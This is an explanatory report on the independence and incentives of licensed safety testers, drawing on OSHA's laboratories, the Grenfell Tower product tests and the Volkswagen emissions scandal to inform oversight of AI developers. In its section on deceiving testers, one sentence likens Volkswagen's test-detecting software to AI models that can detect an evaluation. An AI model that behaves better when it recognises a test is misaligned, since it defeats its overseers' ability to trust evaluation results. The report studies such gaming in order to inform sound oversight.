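# Independence and incentives of licensed safety testers: evidence from regulated industries and its use for AI

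## What is a licensed safety tester, and whom does it answer to?

A licensed safety tester is an organisation or person that a public body has authorised to judge whether a product, or the company that makes it, meets a safety requirement. Many such testers are private companies. In the United States, for example, several workplace safety rules let employers use electrical equipment only after a laboratory has tested and certified it. The federal agency in charge, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), generally leaves that testing to others. Under its *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019), OSHA recognises private laboratories, visits them and can withdraw their recognition.

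Licensed safety testing involves four parties. The manufacturer wants to sell a product. The tester examines the product, or a sample of it, and reports the results. The licensor is the public body that grants the tester's licence, supervises its work and can revoke the licence. The public uses the product, or works beside it, and relies on a report that hardly anyone outside the trade will read.

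A licensed safety tester formally answers to the body that licenses it. In practice it often answers to the manufacturer too, because under many regimes the manufacturer chooses the tester and pays its fees (a client-pays arrangement). The testing exists to protect the public, but the public has no contract with the tester and cannot withdraw its licence.

In US bills and laws on artificial intelligence, an independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private tester that a state licenses or designates to assess AI developers or their systems. An IVO's position between the developer and the state is much like that of OSHA's laboratories between makers of electrical equipment and OSHA.

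### Why states license private testers

A government can check safety itself. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, gives the example of the US Department of Agriculture inspecting meat and poultry. But to test every kind of workplace equipment, an agency would need instruments and engineers for each kind, and enough of both to keep up with new products.

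*Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) advises an agency to ask whether it needs to test in-house and has the lasting resources to do so. If private bodies already have the expertise and a working programme, the agency can spend its staff time on supervising them. This supervision need not cost the taxpayer much. Under the OSHA rule (eCFR, *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*), laboratories pay the full cost of OSHA's reviews and audits in advance.

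Not every product needs an outside tester. Carnahan and Phelps ask an agency to choose a "confidence point" by weighing how likely a product is to be non-compliant, and how serious that would be, against the cost to everyone of proving compliance. They stress that this point is an estimate, not a calculated number. A regulator can more easily trust a manufacturer's own word when the industry has a good record, penalties are stiff or the recall system works. A regulator can also want both independent tests and strong enforcement. For children's products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission calls for independent tests and backs them with penalties, market surveillance and recalls.

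### Kinds of testing

Standards bodies classify tests by who carries them out. In first-party testing the manufacturer tests its own product, in second-party testing the buyer tests it, and in third-party testing a body independent of both does. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) considers a laboratory independent if it has no interest in the organization that supplies the product and no interest as a user of the product. Fees do not count as an interest in this sense, so a laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees for its income is still a third party.

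People who assess AI systems often use "second-party" and "third-party" differently from people who certify products. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines a second-party assessor in its glossary as an outsider with a contract with the company under assessment, and a third-party assessor as an outsider without one. A laboratory that certifies drills for their manufacturer is therefore "third-party" to an electrical engineer and "second-party" to Groves and colleagues, who acknowledge that the line can blur in practice. Anyone who reads that an AI developer commissioned a third-party evaluation needs to know which definition the writer used.

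Testing and certification are separate steps. A test establishes facts about an item, such as the temperature at which its casing softens. Certification is an independent body's written assurance that the product meets the requirement. It may draw on tests, inspections and factory visits.

Under self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its product complies, based on tests it ran or bought, and no outsider need be involved. Carnahan and Phelps think this is generally suitable where failure would do little harm, or where the state can punish the seller and get the product off the market. AI developers currently know much more about their systems than any outsider. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, accepted that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than external ones, but thought them unlikely to suffice because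 a company may go easy on itself. It also noted that pressure to publish self-assessments, the obvious remedy, may lead a company to examine itself less rigorously.

Three further arrangements put the state closer to the decision:

- **Type approval** is official approval of a product design, on the basis of tests of samples, before units of that design may go on sale. Cars in the European Union need it.
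- **Delegated certification** means that a regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees make approval findings on its behalf, as happens with American aircraft.
- **Direct government testing** means that the state's own staff examine the product.

Real regimes combine these arrangements. For example, an official may sign the approval while a private laboratory runs the test in a hall the manufacturer owns.

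### Accreditation, and what "impartial" means

Accreditation is a formal finding by a specialised outside body that a tester is competent to do particular kinds of work. A licence, by contrast, gives a tester a public body's permission to make findings that count in law. Many licensors rely on accreditation or on the standards behind it.

Two of those standards matter most here, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories that test and calibrate. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. According to Carnahan and Phelps, it requires certification decisions to be free of commercial, financial or other pressures that might compromise impartiality.

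The laboratory standard has similar wording. ACCREDIA (2022), Italy's accreditation body, quotes the clauses: a laboratory must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality, must keep looking for risks to it (from ownership, finances, contracts and sales commissions, among other things), and must be able to show how it removes or minimises any risk it finds. A conflict of interest may remain so long as the laboratory manages it, because the standard defines impartiality as the "presence of objectivity", which requires that conflicts either do not exist or "are resolved so as not to adversely influence" the work. The drafters adapted this definition from an older standard for auditors of management systems, and NIST's *Impartiality*, a glossary entry, records that they deleted "independence" from its list of near-synonyms. A likely reason is that ISO/IEC 17025 also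 applies to laboratories inside manufacturing companies, which can hardly be independent, however careful and honest they are.

ACCREDIA's recommendations for checking laboratories show how far this goes, because they classify concrete situations as admissible or not. A laboratory may draw a significant part of its revenue from a few customers if it manages the risk through a risk analysis. It may even belong to its main client, provided it has assessed the risk. ACCREDIA does not accept a management that has made no formal commitment to impartiality, or a risk analysis that nobody updated after a merger. It is stricter in places (a manufacturer's in-house laboratory cannot do regulated work on construction products), but on the whole it accepts conflicts that a laboratory has documented and dealt with, and rejects those that it has ignored. A certificate of accreditation is therefore only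 weak evidence that a tester has no reason to please its client, though it is good evidence of competence.

The chain of checking also has to end at some point. Accreditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and declare for themselves that they comply with it. Carnahan and Phelps describe peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies evaluate one another, as a further source of confidence.

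### Deception and capture

A tester can pass an unsafe product for two quite different reasons.

Suppose a company sends a laboratory ten of its electric heaters, each with a thicker heat shield than the ones it sells in shops. The laboratory tests them properly and all ten pass, but its report is true only of those ten heaters and not of the product. This is deception, in which someone misleads an honest tester about the product, the sample or the facts.

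Now suppose the company sends ordinary heaters and one of them overheats. The engineer knows that this client brings in a third of the laboratory's income and that its contract is up for renewal. She decides that a sensor must have come loose, runs the test again and reports only the second result. This is called capture, which means that a tester's judgement shifts in favour of the company it tests. She may sincerely believe that the sensor was loose, which makes capture hard for outsiders to prove.

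Doctored samples and financial ties to the manufacturer call for different remedies. A laboratory that bought its heaters in a shop would have avoided the trick with the heat shields, but this would not have eased the engineer's worry about the contract. A tester with no financial tie to the manufacturer can still receive a doctored sample.

### Six questions for any regime

Six questions are enough to describe how a regime handles capture and deception. The first two, who chooses the tester and who pays it, bear mainly on capture. The third, who supplies the sample and the information, bears mostly on deception, and accreditors take that risk seriously. ACCREDIA will not accept a laboratory that leaves sampling out of its risk analysis. European Accreditation's *Question on impartiality requirements of ISO/IEC 17025:2017 applied to sampling staff* generally treats it as a harmful conflict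 when the person who draws the sample works for a client with an interest in the result, such as the owner of a drinking-water system. The last three questions bear on both problems: who sees the report, who checks the tester, and what the tester loses by being wrong.

| Regime | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | Who supplies sample and information? | Who sees the report? | Who checks the tester? | What can the tester lose? |
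|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU car approval | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and approval authority | National authority, under EU oversight | Its designation |
| EU medical devices | Manufacturer, among "notified bodies" | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; authorities on request | National authority, with EU experts | Its designation |
| US drug approval | Drug company picks those who run the trials | Drug company, which also pays fees to the regulator | Drug company | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | FDA inspects trial sites | The right to run trials |
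| US aircraft certification | Manufacturer, from its own staff, under the regulator's authority | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | FAA | Authority to act for the FAA |
| US workplace electrical products | Manufacturer, among OSHA's laboratories | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; laboratory may also draw samples | Manufacturer; OSHA reviews files on visits | OSHA | OSHA's recognition |

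The drug row fits the scheme least well, because the people who run the trials hold no licence to approve anything and the FDA judges the evidence itself. A notified body, in the second row, is an organisation, usually private, that an EU member state has designated to assess products. In all five regimes, the manufacturer supplies most of what the tester sees and pays for at least part of the work. The regimes differ more in the last three columns, which cover the state's role.

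### OSHA's laboratories

The last row of the table shows a fairly pure case of the licensed private tester. OSHA calls its testers Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories, or NRTLs. They both test and certify, so OSHA holds them to ISO/IEC 17025:2005 and ISO/IEC 17065:2012. It also adds its own policies.

Manufacturers once had little choice of tester. According to an earlier OSHA directive, the agency's standards used to require or imply certification by either Underwriters Laboratories or Factory Mutual. Other testers claimed that this cost them money and sought the change that became the NRTL rule of 1988. By 2020, manufacturers could choose whichever of 19 recognised companies suited them best, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020), marketing material from Intertek, which sells such testing.

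OSHA's rule requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors whose equipment it tests, and of the employers who have to use tested equipment. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with manufacturers paying for the testing. OSHA's 2019 directive kept the wording but changed how a laboratory can satisfy it. The laboratory must now identify risks to its impartiality and eliminate or control them, so that a reasonable person would still have confidence in the laboratory. This is close to the ISO approach. Some stricter requirements remain. The people who decide on certification must have taken no part in the evaluation, and the laboratory may not help redesign a product that fails.

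To guard against deception, OSHA requires its laboratories' contracts with manufacturers to let the laboratories enter the factory without notice and take products from the production line or from stock for testing. The laboratories must also inspect production runs, because a certificate covers every unit that bears the mark. However, a laboratory may accept test data from outside organisations, including ones that are not independent, if it reviews the data and checks at least once a year that the source is competent.

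OSHA's directive also covers manufacturers that switch laboratories. Before the new laboratory certifies a product, it must have procedures for obtaining the old laboratory's full report, the past year's factory inspection reports, and evidence that the manufacturer has fixed any problems those inspections found. It must then inspect a representative sample itself. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to hide a known defect by switching. But the manufacturer supplies the documents, and they cover products that the first laboratory certified, not products that another laboratory rejected.

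OSHA, the licensor, recognizes a laboratory for five years after reviewing its application, assessing it on site where needed and allowing a period for public comment. It visits each laboratory at least once every two years, though it may replace a visit with a remote assessment. Typically, two or more officials visit for two or three days on an agreed date, and OSHA gets a list of project files beforehand so that it can choose which to read. It can also make an unscheduled visit if it suspects a serious violation. After its first renewal, a laboratory may extend its recognition by certifying that it still complies.

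A laboratory that falls short usually has 90 days to explain the cause and show that it has corrected the fault. If it does not, OSHA can propose to revoke all or part of its recognition, and the laboratory can ask for a hearing. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reported that OSHA revoked Applied Research Laboratories' recognition in February 2008, ending its right to certify equipment under the programme.

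## How can a manufacturer deceive an honest tester?

A manufacturer supplies most of what a tester sees, so it has at least five ways to mislead even a tester who has no wish to please it. Each can be countered by reducing the manufacturer's control, but every countermeasure has a drawback.

### Five methods

Most safety tests follow a published procedure, so the manufacturer knows the speeds, temperatures and timings in advance. It can install software that detects these conditions and switches the product to better behaviour during the test, as Volkswagen did in its diesel cars. AI models that can detect an evaluation raise the same problem. The remedy is a test that nobody can predict, but results from varied tests are harder to compare, so there is good reason to run an unpredictable test alongside the standard one.

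Because the manufacturer chooses and delivers the units to be tested, it can prepare or swap them, as the maker of the heaters with the thick shields did. A tester can take away this choice by buying units in shops, or by taking them off the production line as OSHA's laboratories may do. Neither method works for something that exists only once it is assembled, such as the outer wall of a tower. The manufacturer may supply the parts and help build the test wall, so the tester has to measure the parts as they go in or take the wall apart afterwards.

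A manufacturer commissions the tests, so it can choose which reports others see and withhold bad results, as Boeing withheld facts about the 737 MAX from its regulator. Repeating a test makes this more effective. If a product passes one test in five, a manufacturer that tests it ten times in private has about an 89% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the report it hands over will be genuine. Requiring the manufacturer to disclose every test and give access to the raw data prevents this, provided that someone can find out about any tests it left out. Laboratories could, for instance, report every test they run directly to the licensor.

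A manufacturer can invent or alter records, as staff at the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu did. The manufacturer writes and stores the records, so a tester who reads only a summary has nothing to compare it with. Raw instrument data are harder to fake consistently, and an unannounced visit gives staff no time to alter the files beforehand. A back-check (a repeat test by a second, independent party) does not rely on the manufacturer's records.

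Lastly, a manufacturer can change the product after approval. A certificate also covers units made after the test, and the manufacturer controls their recipe and suppliers. The French company PIP, for example, filled breast implants with unapproved silicone. Unannounced factory inspections and repeat tests of units bought later can catch such changes. Contracts may also require the manufacturer to report changes, but this does little to stop one that intends to hide them.

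### The products at Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), from the public inquiry that followed, examines how manufacturers had tested the materials in the tower's outer wall. The flames spread so fast mainly because the outermost panels consisted of two thin aluminium sheets with polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between them. Foam insulation behind the panels also contributed.

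Arconic made the panels and Celotex made most of the insulation. Kingspan made K15, a rival insulation that the builders hardly used at Grenfell. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a laboratory that had once advised the government, ran fire tests. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) and Local Authority Building Control (LABC) issued certificates, which manufacturers showed to buyers as independent assurance.

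#### Celotex and the hidden boards

Celotex wanted to catch up with Kingspan, which dominated the market for insulation on tall buildings. It failed its first fire test, according to Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding*. In May 2014 it passed a second at BRE's site. The specimen was a complete wall, with the insulation behind cladding panels.

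Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation tested with extra fire resisting materials expert report says* reported that Celotex had added 6 mm-thick magnesium oxide boards to this wall, between the temperature recorders. The panels covering the boards were a different colour from the others and 8 mm thick instead of 12 mm. Neither BRE's test report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned the boards. The Inquiry called this "rigging" the test.

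The false description then reached others through an LABC certificate that Celotex obtained. Celotex employee Jonathan Roper accepted before the Inquiry that the certificate made what people might have dismissed as sales talk look official. He also accepted that this was "intentional, deliberate and dishonest", as Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally dishonestly secured certificate saying product could be used* reported. Celotex gave the certificate to the subcontractor that bought the insulation for Grenfell. The building control officer who signed off the tower said he had also looked at the certificate.

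Celotex says that in April 2018 it commissioned a new test of the wall described in the 2014 report, without the undeclared boards, and that this wall met the criteria. If so, Celotex's 2014 claim may have been true of that wall. But nobody could have known this in 2014, because the only evidence came from a different wall. Even a valid pass would have shown little about Grenfell, where the panels were only 4 mm thick and had a plastic core.

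#### Kingspan

Moore-Bick and colleagues included K15 in their Grenfell report because the way Kingspan tested and marketed it had encouraged unethical practices among other sellers of insulation for tall buildings. Echo Live's *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?* reported their finding that Kingspan "cynically exploited" the industry's poor understanding of fire tests and relied on buyers to trust its claims. A manufacturer can deceive buyers this way without doctoring a sample, by letting them draw a wider conclusion from a test than the test supports, and the laboratory's staff may never hear of it. Kingspan replied that it had long acknowledged "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in part of its British insulation business, but that these did not reflect how the whole group behaves.

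#### Arconic and Test 5B

Arconic relied partly on tests of other products. A British laboratory tested an earlier panel, Reynobond 160 PE, in 1997. Around 2000 Arconic began making a successor, Reynobond 55 PE, with a different kind of polyethylene and different coatings. In July 2006 its British sales representative told senior colleagues that the company had been giving customers certificates that did not apply to the products they were buying, to see whether that would keep them happy.

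By then Arconic had test results for the new panel. Builders either rivet the panel flat to a frame or hang it on rails after a fabricator has folded it into a shallow tray, known as a cassette. In December 2004 CSTB, the French national testing organisation for construction, tested both forms. The riveted panel (Test 5A) achieved European class B. CSTB stopped the cassette test (Test 5B) after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off heat at more than 400 kilowatts.

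Arconic's Claude Wehrle later said that everyone at the company had thought Test 5B was a rogue result. The test standard included a way to check this. It requires at least three specimens and averages their results. If the average falls short, the laboratory may test two more, drop the best and worst of the five, and average the rest. Arconic ordered no further tests of the cassette at the time, and told the market that the panel was class B in either form. It later tested Reynobond panels in various forms, and none reached class B. Moore-Bick and colleagues conclude that by 2011 at the latest Arconic knew that Test 5B was not a rogue result.

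To sell the panel for British housing projects, Arconic needed a BBA certificate. In February 2007 the BBA asked, on a form, for all relevant data from the previous three years, a period that included both French tests. Arconic listed only tests of a version with a fire-resistant core. That May, a BBA project manager asked for fire data on the standard panel. Wehrle sent Test 5A and described it as "the fire reaction certificate", as if there were only one. The BBA issued its certificate in January 2008, and in 2014 Arconic sent a copy to the firm that installed the panels at Grenfell.

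Wehrle argued that Test 5B concerned a single specimen and was not a valid classification, and that the BBA could have asked for more. Moore-Bick and colleagues reject this because the contract obliged Arconic to disclose any test data it had, and the BBA could hardly have asked about a test it did not know about. They found that Arconic had "deliberately and dishonestly" concealed the effect of the fixing method. Wehrle declined to give evidence in person, citing a French law against supplying evidence to foreign proceedings, so the finding rests on documents, his written statement and other witnesses. Claude Schmidt, who spoke for the company, accepted that Test 5B would probably have stayed secret without the fire.

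### Were the testers honest?

A copy of Test 5B would not have been enough to protect the BBA, because it had made itself easy to deceive. Arconic persuaded it to certify the panel as it left the factory, without a fixing method, although nobody installs a panel in that state and the European fire test cannot be run on it. Somebody changed the contract by hand so that it covered cladding "panels" instead of a cladding "system". One BBA witness said that it was for the client to decide what the BBA would assess, and that the BBA would not resist without good reason.

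The BBA also should have noticed that CSTB's classification report limited class B to the riveted form. Instead, it treated the result as valid for the panel in general. Moore-Bick and colleagues do not accuse the BBA of joining in Arconic's concealment, but they say it should have refused to certify an unfabricated panel. A client has less need to falsify results when it can choose what is tested.

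BRE's part in the Celotex test is harder to judge. Two Celotex witnesses had "no doubt" that BRE's test manager knew about the magnesium oxide boards. He vehemently denied it and said he had thought all the panels were 12 mm thick, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25*. Each side had an interest in its own version. If the Celotex witnesses are right, the manager was complicit, and a rule against hidden components would have changed little because he already knew about the boards. If the manager is right, he missed a visible difference in colour. Measuring and photographing every layer during construction would have caught an honest oversight and made complicity much harder to explain away.

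LABC looks more like a victim, on Roper's evidence, though its certificate lent public authority to what had been Celotex's sales claim.

The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks the certifiers' competence. The Inquiry considered UKAS too trusting. UKAS could not review everything a certifier did, so its supervision depended heavily on the certifier's honesty.

### The British reforms

The Inquiry recommended that a public construction regulator assess products and issue certificates itself. The housing ministry (MHCLG) accepted this only in principle. After consulting on its *Construction Products Reform Green Paper* (2025), it proposed to keep private testers and certifiers but license them. The details are in its *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026).

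Testers and certifiers currently need official approval only for work on products under mandatory standards, which cover perhaps 37% of the market (range 29% to 61%). Under the plan, every tester and certifier in the UK would need a licence from the national regulator for construction products. Licence holders would have a legal duty to act in the public interest and would have to report suspected breaches. The regulator could restrict their licences or ban them from operating.

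Several of the proposals bear directly on deception:

- Manufacturers that use certification schemes would have to make it known when they have run tests, and share with the certifier anything that may affect a certificate. The regulator could demand test data for any product.
- The state would build up its own testing capacity. Regulators now compete with private clients for scarce laboratory space, which delays their checks on products already on sale.
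- Where the regulator has specific safety concerns, it could require a product to pass its own assessment before sale.
- UKAS would make more unannounced and randomised inspections. These are visits to testers and certifiers, so they would not by themselves reveal a changed recipe in a factory.

The disclosure rule is meant for cases like Test 5B. But Arconic already had a contractual duty to disclose and ignored it at little risk, because the BBA's main sanction was to withdraw the certificate, and it could not do so over a test it did not know about. A legal duty would be a stronger deterrent than a contractual one if investigators and penalties backed it. MHCLG proposes unlimited fines or imprisonment for breaches of the new regime.

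Housing associations and community groups objected that testing would stay in private hands. Respondents also disagreed about whether anyone could remove the commercial tie between manufacturers and certifiers, and the plan leaves it in place. The plan also has a geographical gap, because the UK will go on recognising products assessed under EU construction law by EU-recognised bodies, which will need no British licence. The duties on manufacturers would still apply to products sold in Britain, which matters because Arconic's most revealing test took place in France.

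Little of this is law yet. In November 2026 the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore wrote in *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) that the government was still considering responses to the White Paper and that no single construction regulator existed. A general safety requirement, which would bring all construction products under regulation, is furthest along. MHCLG (2026) hoped to introduce the rules by the end of 2026 and bring them into force in late 2027. The new offences, the public testing capacity and the single regulator must wait for an Act of Parliament in a later session, according to Gowling WLG's *Construction products reform white paper published*. A separate bill of October 2026 would help those who have paid to repair unsafe buildings recover the money from cladding manufacturers, according to a government release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

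### Where tuning ends and fraud begins

Every sensible manufacturer designs with the test in mind. If a heater has to stay below a certain temperature at six points, its maker will insulate those six points. Every heater sold has the same insulation as the one tested, so the report is true. The heater may still overheat at a seventh point, but that is a fault in the test, which the licensor should change.

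The class B result for Arconic's riveted panel assumed an air gap of at least 50 mm behind the panel, while later tests used 20 mm, which Moore-Bick and colleagues consider more realistic. A manufacturer may reasonably test the more favourable gap if the report states it and the seller claims the result only for walls built that way. But Wehrle wrote to colleagues in 2013 that the tests had not really reflected the riveted system, and in 2016 that Arconic had got its class B by "arranging" the system to pass. Moore-Bick and colleagues could not establish what the arranging involved. They conclude that the test was probably unrepresentative in some respects, and that Arconic knew its results were unreliable.

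The Celotex case is much clearer because the company concealed the magnesium oxide boards in its test wall. Testing a wall with such boards is legitimate. If Celotex had declared them, the pass would have been honest but of little use for selling insulation to builders who did not plan to buy the boards.

To decide whether a manufacturer has committed fraud, we can ask whether people who rely on the report would still draw the same conclusion if they knew what the manufacturer knew about how it got the result. By this standard, the hidden boards, the missing Test 5B and Volkswagen's software all count as fraud, but the heater's maker is innocent unless he knows about the seventh point and keeps quiet. This is a better guide than asking whether the product on sale differs from the product in the laboratory, which would identify Celotex's fraud but miss Volkswagen's. Volkswagen's showroom cars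 had the same software as the cars in the test, but the cars behaved differently once the test was over.

The drawback is that it depends on what the manufacturer knew, which a tester can rarely find out. The Inquiry got many of Arconic's internal documents only through the police, who had obtained them using two European Investigation Orders. The Inquiry's findings of dishonesty are also not criminal verdicts. Around the end of September 2026, the police handed case files on the fire to the Crown Prosecution Service, which has not yet decided on charges. MHCLG confirmed that one of the files concerns the ministry itself.

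## How did car regulators respond to emissions cheating, and did it work?

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on for the test and weakened them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health and the environment. American law calls such software a defeat device and forbids it.

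### How researchers exposed the software

In an official emissions test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. Software can easily recognise the test because hardly anyone on a real road follows such a schedule without turning the steering wheel. The EPA's notice of violation listed steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the inputs to Volkswagen's software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted to a second calibration (set of engine settings) intended to run only during certification tests.

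The evidence came from outside the approval system. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000 to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The engineers tested three cars that had each been driven a few thousand miles, after checking them for faults (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS), which samples the exhaust as the car moves, and drove it on five Californian routes covering a motorway, a mountain road and three city centres. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

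In the road tests, Vehicle A, which used a catalyst that traps NOx, emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Vehicle B, which injected urea into the exhaust to break NOx down, emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Vehicle C also used urea and kept to the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Yet A and B both passed the official test on rollers at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator. The road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx than cold ones, so a cold start could not explain the higher emissions on the road.

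Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, and they warned against generalising from three cars. The university later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The EPA and CARB demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reported that Volkswagen had put the software in 11 million cars worldwide.

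### Why European type approval missed it

In the European Union, national authorities grant type approval. They designate licensed testers, called "technical services", to carry out or witness the tests. Approval in one member state is valid in all. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, points out that before the reforms a carmaker could choose any of 28 national authorities. Carmakers also chose and paid their technical services, and most tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories.

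The test rules made deception easy. The laboratory cycle dated from 1990 and simulated a 20-minute, 11 km drive at an average of 34 km/h. The manufacturer used a prototype and could run the test many times before inviting the technical service to watch. Some manufacturers also gained from details that the rules left open, such as tyre pressure, brake adjustment and whether the alternator was switched on. Carmakers did not have to tell the authority how their software controlled emissions, although makers of heavy vehicles did.

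There were also reasons to suspect capture. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that authorities and technical services ran only the minimum checks the law required, and that fees made up a significant part of their income. It also says that member states should have considered the conflicts of interest that may arise when carmakers hire technical services. Transport & Environment went further and blamed "regulatory capture", but the inquiry's findings do not prove that. Authorities also differed widely in staff, money and expertise, and hardly anyone suspected defeat devices in passenger cars.

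Deception can explain why the cars passed, but not why so little happened after 2011, when the Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. Most member states ran no further tests to find out why. When several member states retested diesels after the scandal, almost all recent models exceeded the limits on the road, some by a factor of more than ten. Equipment that would have kept the cars within the limits already existed, but the inquiry concluded that, to save money, some manufacturers had chosen technology that complied only in the laboratory.

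### The American system missed it too

In the United States, carmakers run the approval tests themselves, with no outside tester present, and send the results to the EPA. The agency repeats about 15% of the tests, some chosen at random and others by risk, and also tests cars already in use. Carmakers cannot shop for a lenient tester because a single federal agency does the checking itself.

Even so, Volkswagen's cars passed for years. A confirmatory test can expose invented results or a specially prepared prototype, but if it follows the same published cycle as the first test, the software will detect it too. CARB's laboratory, which is independent of Volkswagen, also measured low emissions from Vehicles A and B. In September 2015 the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its confirmatory tests (Vehicle Service Pros, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the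 Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, 2015).

The American advantage came more from what happened after the cheating was discovered. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and other crimes, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.45 billion civil penalty. It also agreed to put $2.925 billion into a fund to reduce NOx, to invest $2 billion in charging for electric vehicles and in promoting them, and to refit most of the cars or take them off the market.

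In Europe, by contrast, the European Court of Auditors found in early 2019 that no member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules. Volkswagen had paid €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony, but for unfair economic advantages and poor supervision rather than for breaking those rules. The Dutch consumer authority had also fined it €450,000, the most Dutch law allowed for unfair commercial practices. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom for failing to penalise Volkswagen.

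### What the European Union changed

The main reform against deception is the real-driving emissions (RDE) test. It uses the same kind of portable equipment as the West Virginia study, on public roads in traffic, with urban, rural and motorway sections. A car's average NOx must stay below the limit over the whole trip and over the urban section alone. Because the test resembles an ordinary drive, it is hard for software to detect it and switch to cleaner settings. A new, longer laboratory cycle, the WLTP, is used alongside the RDE test and gives manufacturers less freedom in setting up the car.

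The on-road limit is looser than the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. The Commission proposed 128 mg/km for diesels, but the final rules allowed 168 mg/km at first and then 114.4 mg/km, partly because portable instruments are less precise. The on-road test also does not cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7 °C. Since 2016, manufacturers have also had to declare every strategy by which a car changes its emissions control in particular conditions. If a later test uncovers an undeclared strategy, the omission is itself a breach.

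The other main reform is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which applies from September 2020. It requires national market surveillance authorities to test cars already on sale, and lets them demand access to a car's software and algorithms. Each country must run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered, and at least five in total. Countries that run more than five must devote at least a fifth of the minimum to emissions. These numbers are small. Based on 2016 registrations, the Netherlands would have to test 11 vehicles, only three of them for emissions.

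The Commission now tests cars too, at its own expense. It selects production vehicles, which the manufacturer must supply in return for fair compensation, or borrows registered ones with their owners' consent. The manufacturer must also hand over the settings needed to reproduce the original test. The Commission's research centre planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, at least as many as the EPA averaged between 2009 and 2013. Testing production and registered cars helps guard against prototypes specially prepared for the approval test and changes made after approval.

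Several provisions aim at capture:

- The authority that approves cars and the one that checks them on the market must work independently of each other, though they may belong to the same organisation.
- The Commission reviews how national authorities grant approvals and supervise technical services, and examines a random sample of approvals.
- If the Commission uses a technical service for its own tests, it may not pick the one that ran the original approval test.
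- An authority that finds another country's approval unlawful must refuse to recognise it. If the country that granted the approval objects, the Commission decides.
- Technical services that falsify results face penalties, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

The Commission can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, but only if no member state has already fined it for the same breach. The maximum fine for the more than 8 million cars Volkswagen recalled in the EU would have been over €240 billion, far more than any regulator would impose. The European Court of Auditors could not judge whether the fines would deter manufacturers, because national authorities had no history of fining carmakers and the law gives little guidance on the amount.

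Authorities must also take account of results published by recognised third parties when choosing which cars to check, so a study like West Virginia's can trigger an official test. But only tests by or for an authority or the Commission count when deciding that a car fails to comply. Portable equipment can cost about €80,000, which is a further obstacle. Roadside sensors are cheaper and less accurate, but good enough to pick out the worst cars for proper testing.

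The reforms have others check the testers' work, but do little about the fact that carmakers pay the testers. The European Court of Auditors lists the main weaknesses that the Parliament found and the Commission's remedies. None of these remedies stops manufacturers from choosing and paying the technical service that tests their cars.

### Are newer cars cleaner?

By November 2018, 463 diesel models from 28 brands had met the interim on-road standard, which allowed no more than 168 mg/km in an RDE test, according to the German motoring club ADAC. Diesels built to the Euro 5 standard of 2011 had averaged about 800 mg/km on the road, and those built to the first version of Euro 6 had averaged about 450 mg/km. The European Court of Auditors attributes the reduction to more effective exhaust treatment, which cars needed to pass the road test.

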